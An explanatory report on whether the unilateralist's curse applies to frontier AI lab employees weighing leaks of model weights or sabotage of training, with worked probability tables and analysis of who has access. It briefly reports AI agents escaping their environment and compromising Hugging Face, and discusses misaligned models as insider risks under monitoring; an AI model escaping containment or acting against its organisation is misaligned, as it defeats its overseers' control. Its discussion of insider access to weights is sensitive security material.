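# Does the unilateralist's curse apply to AI lab employees considering drastic action?

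## What the unilateralist's curse says and why it is applied to AI lab staff

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of well-meaning people to carry out a harmful action too often when any one of them can do it alone. Suppose an engineer at a company that builds frontier AI models believes the newest one is dangerous. Her managers have listened and disagree. She is considering leaking the model or disrupting work on it to protect people outside the company, and she could do either without anyone's consent. A few colleagues are in the same position, and none has acted. If the argument behind the curse is right, their inaction is some evidence that she is wrong, and she should trust her own judgment less the more such colleagues there are.

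The most valuable thing she could leak is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, called the weights part of a company's "crown jewels" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Disruption means stopping or spoiling the company's work from inside. "Drastic action" covers unauthorised leaks and disruption, but not objecting, reporting through lawful channels or resigning.

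Lab staff can easily find reasons to worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (making a model reliably do what its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a letter arguing for a deliberate pace of development. Signing a letter is far less drastic than leaking model weights, but security planners already allow for insiders who go further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists ideology, along with money and foreign recruitment, as a reason an insider can turn against their employer. Readers of the forum post *OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work* argued openly over whether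 deliberately doing bad work is ever defensible, and several replied that the honest course is to quit.

### The model and its arithmetic

The warning to the engineer comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In its opening example, a group of scientists accidentally makes a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

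The paper uses leaks as examples throughout. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. The paper also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War to the press, as a possible counterexample, since many people think he was right. *Unilateralist's curse*, a short reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, lists leaks about weapons technologies first among its examples. So the idea needs little extension to cover an employee with access to a powerful model.

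The model has N able actors, people who could each carry out an initiative without the others' consent. An initiative is an action whose value is in dispute, such as publishing an AI model's weights. Its true value, V*, is what it would add to or take from the common good, and nobody knows V*. Each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus an independent error, d, and acts only if that estimate is above zero. If anyone acts, the initiative happens.

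Suppose that the initiative is in fact harmful, so that V* is below zero. One person gets it wrong when V* + d comes out above zero, which is to say when the error d is larger than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Then one person rightly holds back with probability F(−V*), and wrongly acts with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*).

For the harm to stay undone, all N people have to hold back. Their errors are independent, so the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody acts. The probability of the harmful initiative going ahead is therefore

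P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the initiative's true value is −1. The chance that a person's error is below 1, written F(1), is 0.841, so each person has a 15.9% chance of mistaking the harmful initiative for a good one. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.422, so the chance that somebody acts is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues say the probability passes 50% at four people. It is actually 49.9% at four and passes 50% at five, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

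An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also gives the expected loss, which is the true value multiplied by the chance that somebody acts. The expected loss is 0.16 for one person deciding alone and 0.58 for a group of five people with the same skill and the same good intentions.

Each of the five would judge this initiative correctly 84% of the time. If they averaged their estimates and acted only when the average was positive, they would go wrong about 1.3% of the time (author's own calculation). But if the group acts whenever a single member is in favour, only the highest estimate counts and the information in the others is wasted. As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, while its highest estimate moves further above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem,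 an eighteenth-century result on why large groups of fairly competent people tend to be right.

When any one member can act alone, a group is also much more likely to go ahead with a bad initiative than to miss a good one. If the initiative had a true value of +1, the world would miss out only if all five people underestimated it enough to hold back, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand (author's own calculation).

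The number depends on how bad they are. This report's author calculated the figures below from the paper's formula, with the same normally distributed errors.

| True value of the initiative | One person wrongly acts | At least one of five wrongly acts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The unit here is the standard deviation of people's errors, so a true value of −1 means a harm about as large as the typical mistake in estimating it. When the harm is three times that size, it almost never happens that one of five people goes ahead by mistake. The curse is therefore a problem mainly when the harm is small relative to people's errors, but such a harm can still be catastrophic if their estimates are poor enough. If everyone's errors doubled, an initiative in the −2 row would move up to the −1 row, and its chance of going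 ahead would rise from 11% to 58%. The engineer seems to be in roughly this situation, with errors that are large even compared with a serious harm. She is trying to work out what the world will look like some years after a leak of a technology with no close precedent, and her colleagues can hardly be doing much better.

### An argument borrowed from auctions

Bostrom and colleagues took the structure from the winner's curse, a finding about auctions that Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described in 1971. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, sets out their reasoning. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, which holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it. Each company has its experts estimate that amount. The estimates may be right on average, but they vary a great deal. The company with the highest estimate tends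 to win the auction, and then finds less oil than it expected. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, note that the tracts a company won were not a random sample of those it had bid on.

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested this in 1983 with jars of coins and paper clips. In 48 auctions, business students at Boston University bid for jars that were each worth $8. Thaler reports that the students' average estimate was only $5.13. Despite this underestimate, the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01.

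That result applies to the engineer even if AI staff as a group lean against leaking, out of loyalty or caution. The group's average view may be well on the safe side, but the member most in favour of leaking still decides whether a leak happens. According to a note in the 2013 version of the paper, a bias towards pessimism may offset the curse for a while, but as long as large errors remain possible, the chance of a mistake keeps rising with the number of people. An optimistic bias would make the curse worse, but the curse arises in the model even though errors are symmetric around zero.

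The curse also doesn't require anyone to be selfish. A bidder for oil wants a profit, whereas every person in the 2016 model wants only what is best for everyone, and the model still produces the 58% figure. Selfish motives would be a further source of bad decisions. This makes the argument uncomfortable for a conscientious employee. She may examine her motives honestly, find them good, and be no safer from the mistake, because the model already assumes good motives.

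### Where the argument has most force

Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, replied to the paper within months in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepted its argument, which "has the advantage of being true", and asked where in practice anyone should worry about it. He thought that in much of life they need not. A researcher who screens molecules by computer and finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and society gains from the attempts even though most people are usually right.

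Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, and he picks out tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), weakly regulated areas and new technologies. His example of a tail risk is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Scientists defended it with the ordinary tools of laboratory safety, which nobody had designed for disasters on that scale. Tail risks also leave little data, so people rely on theoretical models and their estimates vary more. The errors in the table above therefore get larger, and "the curse bites harder". For weak regulation, Armstrong cites leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no good way to catch a harmful product that its designers had let through.

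Armstrong named "future—not current—artificial intelligence" as one technology that belongs under all three headings. Excluding current AI was reasonable in April 2016, but it looks less reasonable now. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

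Armstrong was thinking of large technology companies that can release a product to many people at once. Later work on AI has also focused on companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to developers racing towards artificial general intelligence, who each believe they would be a safer steward than their rivals and add to the danger by hurrying. But Armstrong's reasons apply at least as well to an individual with access to weights. Once outsiders have downloaded a model, they can copy it, alter it and pass it on beyond the developer's reach, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats release as irreversible. An engineer who leaks weights has no equivalent of the malaria researcher's years of trials in which to catch a mistake. If she disrupts a training run instead, her employer can probably restart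 it, so the argument against her acting is weaker.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that in most areas lone action does far more good than harm, and Armstrong would largely agree. It also argues that in areas that need special care, such as weapons technology, people already widely understand the dangers, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This second claim is harder to apply to AI, because there is no settled view of the danger. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than fifty companies signed a letter calling open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, essential to American leadership. They signed it in the same weeks of 2026 in which the thousand employees asked for a deliberate pace. An employee who thinks publishing weights would be a public service and a colleague who thinks it would be a disaster can each point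 to respectable people who agree.

### What has to be true of the engineer's case

The formula follows mathematically from assumptions that Bostrom and colleagues made. Whether it describes an AI company depends on whether those assumptions hold there.

The unilateralist's curse requires several people who are able to act. If the engineer is the only person who could carry out the leak, N is 1 and the formula gives only her own 15.9% chance of error. People who share her worry but couldn't carry out the leak don't count toward N.

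The 58% chance that somebody acts assumes that the five engineers' errors are independent. If all five formed their view from the same mistaken internal memo, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case where all five make an identical error, the chance that somebody acts falls back to 15.9% (author's own calculation). Bostrom and colleagues conceded in 2013 that real people in this position are unlikely to have independent information, and said that a model that allowed for this would be far more complex.

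The unilateralist's curse requires the people deciding to share values, because its model treats an error as a wrong estimate of something that has one true value for everybody. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020) illustrates the alternative with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where each bidder's valuation is a matter of taste and does not depend on anyone else's. The winning bidder has not overestimated anything. Similarly, one engineer might accept a serious risk of disaster to keep a powerful technology out of a single company's hands, while another would not. Better information might never lead them to agree, and calling the bolder one mistaken assumes what needs to be shown.

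For the curse to arise in full, a single act must be decisive, meaning that it brings about the outcome whatever the others do. Bostrom and colleagues extend this to cases where one person can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. They give an example from Norse myth: the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. In theory, disruption at an AI company has the same form. Training continues only while everyone who could stop it allows it, so the person with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it continues. If others can reverse the act, Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the problem, with effort wasted on undoing mistakes and perhaps a tug-of-war between the two sides.

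The paper also assumes that the people able to act are naive, meaning that each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, without asking what it means that the others have not acted. People who cite the paper often leave this condition out. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later reply, accepts the formal result but shows how much it depends on this assumption. The engineer's choice makes a difference only if nobody else is going to act. In that case, the others have presumably considered the same question and decided against acting, and she has no special reason to think herself wiser. Someone who reasons this way will not simply follow her own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues build on the same reasoning in their principle of conformity, the rule that a person in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse.

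In theory the winner's curse cannot occur among fully rational bidders, but it occurs regularly in experiments. Samuelson and Bazerman gave students a puzzle in which they could bid for a company. Its shares are worth between $0 and $100 each to the present owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners know the value, and they accept any bid at least that high. A bid of $60 therefore succeeds only when the shares are worth $60 or less to the owners. On average, those shares are worth $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 a share. Every other positive bid also loses money on average, so the right answer is not to bid. Thaler reports that over 90% of the students bid, most between $50 and $75. In a later study, 69 students played the game twenty times with real money and feedback after each round, and five learned not to bid.

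The evidence from real markets is more mixed. Thaler cites an analysis of offshore oil leases in which 12 of 18 firms or consortiums would have made more money by bidding less, while *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions that found impressively rational behaviour. But oil companies bid hundreds of times and can look up how their old leases turned out, whereas an employee considering a leak will do it once, if ever, and has no past leaks of her own to learn from. In that respect she is much more like the students than the oil companies, and unless somebody has told her about the curse, it is probably safest to assume she would act on her own estimate.

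## How many people are able to act?

The engineer's company may employ thousands of people, but most of them couldn't leak its newest model, so they don't count toward N, the number of people able to act.

To find N, the number of people able to act, an employee first has to define the initiative exactly. If it is publishing one particular model's weights, only people who can access those weights count. But if the harm would come from any frontier model's weights being freely available, a leak at a rival lab would have the same outcome, so she also has to count the people there who could leak. She has probably never met them and doesn't know how many there are.

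### Headcounts in 2026

Headcount is the easiest number to find. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, looked up three companies' employee counts on LinkedIn on 28 July 2026 to find out what share of their employees had signed the letter on pacing AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports an official number for Anthropic from the company's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

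| Company | Employees | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 28 July 2026 | LinkedIn (Trask) |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Share prospectus |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 28 July 2026 | LinkedIn (Trask) |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 28 July 2026 | LinkedIn (Trask) |

The LinkedIn figure for Anthropic is higher than the official one from two months later, even though the company was hiring fast. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate from the end of 2024, when it had roughly 940 people, it would have had about 4,500 in late July, and the LinkedIn figure would be nearly a quarter too high (author's calculation). People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some probably don't update them when they leave a company. The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind could be off by as much.

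This hardly matters for most initiatives, because headcount is close to N only for actions that nearly everyone at the company could take, such as passing on a message that management sent to all staff.

### Who can reach the weights

Model weights are files, so a company can keep them on a few secured servers and control who has access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), contrasts weights with research methods, which a company can't confine to one place. Fewer employees should therefore be able to leak weights than anything else they might leak.

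In May 2025, Anthropic referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" among its own staff, but gave no figure. If one employee in a hundred could do it, a company of 5,300 would have 53 such employees (author's illustration).

The remark remains in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic made it to explain why one of its security standards would not cover sophisticated insiders. The company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through users defeating the model's safeguards than through theft. So Anthropic regarded N, the number of people able to act, as small but not zero, and it chose not to require that this standard stop those people.

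Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its definitions don't separate employees who can reach weights from those who can't. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, every company in the industry should prevent even malicious employees with the most access from getting much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The controls would also have to bind contractors and the chief executive. A company that managed this would bring N close to zero for the worst initiatives. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

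Anthropic (2026) published non-binding security plans in October 2024 and keeps them on its website. Some of the measures lower N. Staff get access to weights only for a limited time and with as few permissions as possible, and researchers get tools that let them work without touching the weights. Clearance levels limit who can see other sensitive material. Anthropic said at the time that many of its planned security measures were already in place.

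Temporary access lowers the number of people who can act at any one moment, but it may lower the total over a year by less. If a different person holds access each month, only one person can act on any given day, but twelve people will have been able to act by the end of the year.

The plans also require more than one person to authorise access. In the strict sense, this reduces N to zero, since nobody can go ahead alone. Two people can both be mistaken, so the curse remains, but it is much weaker. In the earlier example of five people, the chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead falls from 58% to 18% if two of them must agree instead of one (author's own calculation). The safeguard depends on the second person considering what the access is for, because if they approve requests out of habit, one person is still making the decision.

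For disruption, N is the number of people who can change the systems that a training run relies on. This group may only partly overlap with the people who have access to weights. Anthropic's plans include mandatory review of code before it goes into use, so an engineer who wanted to sabotage the work by changing that code would have to get the change past a colleague.

### Who knows the methods

If the engineer considered leaking research methods instead, far more people would be able to do the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They matter a great deal commercially. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

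The same training recipe can exist as code, as internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is too large for anyone to memorize, but some methods can be explained in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Experts at their workshop said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

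A small team can sometimes keep a method secret, but many methods are useless until engineers and IT staff apply them, so more people have to learn them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the risk of a leak generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with a method. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, people and systems so that fewer individuals know everything. This could work very well for the large pipeline, where dozens of people might each know a part but only a handful could leak the whole. It helps much less with an idea that fits into two sentences, because anyone who needs the idea has to know all of it.

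Most companies would also find strict compartmentalisation hard to combine with fast research. At the two highest of the report's five security levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and it might need government help.

A bigger N doesn't by itself make methods the greater worry, because the harm differs. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method is of little use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to build a model with it, although they could sell it to someone who has them. To a developer with those resources, it can be worth more than any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that stole this method before publication would have gained no finished model, but could have improved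 every model it trained from then on.

Other companies may find the same method independently, sometimes within weeks. Their staff could then make it public too, but a leak would reveal less. Both N and the size of the harm can therefore change while an engineer is deciding whether to leak the method.

### Who knows something worth disclosing

The largest group consists of people who know a fact that outsiders would want to know, such as a worrying test result or an incident that the company hasn't reported. They don't need access to the model's weights or an understanding of how it works.

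Anthropic's policy gives a rare published figure for how many people are able to act. The company used to share unredacted versions of its regular model risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised them only to "at least 200" employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information may be sensitive enough to need tighter limits, especially as the company grows. If only 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, fewer than 4% of staff can disclose the redacted passages, whereas previously most of them might have been able to (author's calculation).

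Keeping N small has a drawback for unredacted reports that it doesn't have for model weights. Anthropic points out that the employees who see these reports can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out something important. Reducing N leaves fewer people to notice such omissions. A company that cut N to one or two would be well protected against a mistaken leak, but it would struggle to catch its own mistakes or cover-ups.

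Much of what people in this group might do also isn't drastic. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. When the engineer counts the people who could make an unauthorised leak, she should leave out anyone whose disclosure her employer or the law would allow.

### Who the payroll leaves out

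Some of the people who could act aren't employees, so an employee headcount leaves them out. Contractors may work with the same code and documents as staff. Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of its members receive the risk reports, and the current policy requires that outside reviewers see nearly unredacted versions in certain cases. Any of these people could disclose what they read.

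Former employees are harder to count. People who leave lose access to the weights but keep what they remember, so for methods and facts worth disclosing, N includes people who left last year, at least until the information is out of date. Even for weights, the total number of people who have had the chance to act keeps rising. As a hypothetical example, if 40 people have access and ten of them are replaced each year, 70 people will have had access after three years.

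Hiring also increases the number of people able to act. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in less than a year, apparently in 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic's growth from 940 to 5,300 took 21 months. If one employee in ten knew a particular method throughout those 21 months, N for that method rose from 94 to 530 (author's own illustration), which increased the chance that somebody would act. A company can hold N down as it grows, as Anthropic did with its risk reports, but only by deliberately tightening access.

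The engineer also can't count people who turned the work down among those who held back, because they never had anything to leak. Suppose 100 people had the skills to work on her model, but 40 refused because they thought it too dangerous. The other 60 took the job, and none of them has leaked anything. She can count only those 60 as having held back. They also tended to be less alarmed to begin with, so their inaction is weaker evidence than that of 60 people picked at random from the 100.

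The engineer should count a colleague who had access, considered leaking and quit instead, because that person did hold back. But a colleague who still has access and has never considered leaking hasn't judged it to be a bad idea. The formula assumes that all N people have formed an estimate. If only six of the twenty colleagues who could leak have considered it, the engineer has only six opinions to learn from, and she usually doesn't know which colleagues hold them.

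AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, may also belong in the count. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that, for US government agencies and their contractors, a model that has authorised access and can act against its organisation's wishes poses the same kind of risk as a human insider. Anthropic's policy already counts AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor. It is unclear how many actors a thousand agents should count as if they are all copies of one model and likely to make the same mistakes. The curse also concerns people who mean well, while a misaligned model may be pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

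## How the risk grows from five people to thousands

At a frontier company, a few dozen people may be able to leak the weights, and several thousand may be able to leak something most of the staff know. The table below applies the formula of Bostrom and colleagues, P = 1 − F(−V*)^N, to groups of up to 5,000 people (author's own calculations). The calculations use their assumptions that errors are independent and normally distributed and that actors are naive.

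| True value of the initiative | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 11% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 13% | 74% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| −5 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.14% |

If the true value of acting is −3, each person has about a 1 in 740 chance of wrongly deciding to act. A group of five is very unlikely to include anyone who acts, but a group of a thousand equally careful people probably would, and a group of 5,000 almost certainly would.

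In the bottom rows, where mistakes are very rare, the group's risk is close to one person's risk multiplied by N. At −4, each person has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of making the mistake, so a thousand people give a risk of about 3%. Going from 100 people to 5,000 raises the risk almost fifty-fold, but only to 15%. At −5, even 5,000 people give a risk of only about one in 700. So if errors are normally distributed, a company that grows from a small team to thousands of staff should expect somebody to do something moderately harmful, but can still be fairly confident that nobody will do something extremely harmful by honest mistake.

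### The largest of many errors

The initiative goes ahead whenever the largest error in the group is bigger than the harm. In a group of five, the largest error averages 1.16 standard deviations, according to a table from the University of Washington. For bigger groups, a simple formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives averages of 2.5 for 100 people, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.7 for 5,000. Among a thousand engineers, the one who most overrates a leak therefore does so by 3.2 standard deviations on average. That is usually enough to make an initiative worth −3 look good, but usually not one worth −4.

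The average grows slowly because large normal errors are so rare. The share of errors above some size x falls roughly in line with e^(−x²/2). In a group of N people, the largest error should sit near the point that only one error in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives

x = √(2 ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is a rough argument, but *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof that the average largest error can never be higher than this. Choose any positive number k and raise e to the power of k times each person's error. The result for the largest error is one of these N terms, so it can't exceed their sum, and the sum averages N × e^(k²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average largest error is at most (ln N)/k + k/2. This bound is tightest when k is √(2 ln N), and it then equals √(2 ln N).

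The bound is somewhat too high for a group the size of an AI company. It gives 3.7 for 1,000 people, but the true average is 3.2. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) includes a correction term that removes most of the gap. With or without this correction, the average largest error grows very slowly with group size. It would reach 4.9 only in a group of about a million people (author's own calculation).

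The largest error also becomes more predictable as the group grows. Its standard deviation is 0.67 in a group of five and 0.35 in a group of a thousand, by the same approximation used for the averages. This is why the column for 1,000 people drops sharply, from 74% at −3 to 3% at −4. A group of a thousand will nearly always include someone who is wrong by about three standard deviations, but seldom anyone who is wrong by four.

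Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that when several people estimate the value of the same thing with equal biases, the person with the highest estimate is also the one with the largest error. If one of ten bidders has a perfect estimate, that bidder wins only if all nine others err on the low side, which happens about once in five hundred auctions. Similarly, an engineer who had studied a leak for months and judged its value exactly right would hardly ever have the highest estimate among ten people. If anyone acted on a high estimate, it would most likely be a colleague who understood the matter less well.

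### When a few people are badly wrong

The results so far assume that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. Bostrom and colleagues used this distribution for their worked examples, but their general formula allows any other. A common alternative is Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, so extreme errors are more frequent. A number called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy the tails are. The next table uses three degrees of freedom, with the errors rescaled so that their standard deviation is still 1 (author's own calculations).

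| True value of the initiative | 5 people, normal errors | 5 people, heavy-tailed errors | 1,000 people, normal errors | 1,000 people, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | 38% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 11% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 74% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 3% | 95% |
| −5 | 0.0001% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 80% |

When a small group faces a small harm, heavy-tailed errors lower the risk. Their standard deviation is the same as that of normal errors, so if a few errors are huge, the rest have to be smaller than usual. In a large group, heavy tails greatly increase the risk. For an initiative worth −4 and a thousand people, it rises from 3% to 95%. Even at −10, where normal errors would make action extremely unlikely in any group of humans, 5,000 people would have a 65% chance of including somebody who acts.

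With these heavy tails, the largest error also keeps growing as the group does, roughly doubling when the group becomes eight times as large. With normal errors, it rises only from 3.2 to 3.8 as the group grows from 1,000 people to 8,000. This changes which acts a company should fear most. For a thousand people with normal errors, the expected loss is 2.2 from an act whose true value is −3 and only 0.12 from one at −4, so extreme acts hardly matter. With heavy tails, the expected loss is 3.8 at −4 and 4.0 at −5 (author's own calculations).

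A handful of employees with unusually large errors can have much the same effect as heavy tails. Suppose that 990 of the thousand people have ordinary errors and the other ten have errors three times as large, perhaps because they have misunderstood how the model works. For an initiative worth −4, the chance that somebody acts rises from 3% to 63%, and nearly all of the increase comes from those ten (author's own illustration). Good average judgment among staff is therefore little reassurance.

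There is good evidence that experts' errors have heavy tails in fields where people can check them. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories, and compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors were normal, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty. In medicine 2% of pairs did, and in the comparisons between laboratories 12% did. Student's t distributions, mostly with about two or three degrees of freedom, fitted the data far better than the normal curve, so the second table is close to what he found.

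Some of that excess comes from scientists who understated their own uncertainty. Bailey also blames plain mistakes and unforeseen influences. For example, physicists at a large particle collider near Geneva discovered after some years that electric current leaking from a local railway line was disturbing the magnets. Bailey found much thinner tails, at around ten degrees of freedom, when six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass. But when the same laboratories analysed chemicals in salmon or sediment, the tails were as heavy as everyone else's.

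Unlike those six laboratories, an employee who judges the effects of a leak can't repeat the measurement or compare it with a reference value, and she may never learn that she left something out. It would be surprising if she made large errors less often than medical researchers do.

### How far apart AI researchers are

Surveys of AI risk give some idea of how widely informed people's judgments vary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. Well-known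 individuals are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers it practically zero.

At least part of the spread is almost certainly error. In the 2023 survey, another 661 researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or loss of power because humans can't control advanced AI. Any outcome that fits this question also fits the broader one, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question.

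These answers can show the effect of a wide spread without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose that disrupting a training run would do more good than harm only if the risk of extinction were 70% or more, and that the real risk is far lower. About one researcher in twenty gave an answer of at least 70%. Five people drawn at random from this population would include at least one such researcher 23% of the time, and a hundred people would 99.4% of the time (author's own illustration). Thinking the risk is high is far from enough to make someone sabotage their employer, since the act might not reduce the risk at all and the person could lose their career or their freedom.

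The answers also have a long tail only at the high end. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, while a minority gave answers as high as 70% or more. This makes the curse look worse for acts motivated by alarm, such as disruption, because a few people are far more alarmed than the rest. An employee who wants to publish weights as a public service is more likely to think the danger is small. Many researchers are at that end of the range, but on this question none of them can answer below zero.

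That limit is the best reason to doubt the heavy-tailed figures. A probability also can't exceed 100%, which is only 3.6 standard deviations above the researchers' mean. If the engineer's decision depended on a single probability, extreme errors like those in the second table could hardly occur.

But to value a leak, an employee has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how much her leak would change that likelihood, and how much damage people would do with the leaked model in the meantime. She then multiplies some of these estimates together. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 70% and thinks a leak would cut it by a tenth expects to lower the risk by seven percentage points. A colleague who also expects a cut of a tenth but puts the risk at 5% expects to lower it by half a point, one fourteenth as much (author's own illustration). If the colleague also expects a much smaller cut,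 the gap widens further.

Experts' estimates shift by large factors when one assumption changes. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published in mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the people alive. Their median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly in the years to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Quantities calculated by multiplying uncertain factors tend to have a long upper tail. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal therefore seems the better guess for judgments about AI catastrophe, though the surveys give no reason to choose three degrees of freedom in particular.

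How much people disagree is also an imperfect guide to how wrong they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across forecasts on many questions about AI, disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Close agreement can mislead as well. Kauk put the extinction question to 241 language models, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' had. He thinks the models probably reflect the same training data, including published polls of experts, so they could easily all be wrong together.

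Estimates also depend a lot on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question, and attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. Lab staff are self-selected too, because they chose to take the job. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, reports that leading AI researchers talk of odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Those figures come from researchers who speak up, and their quieter colleagues may well think differently.

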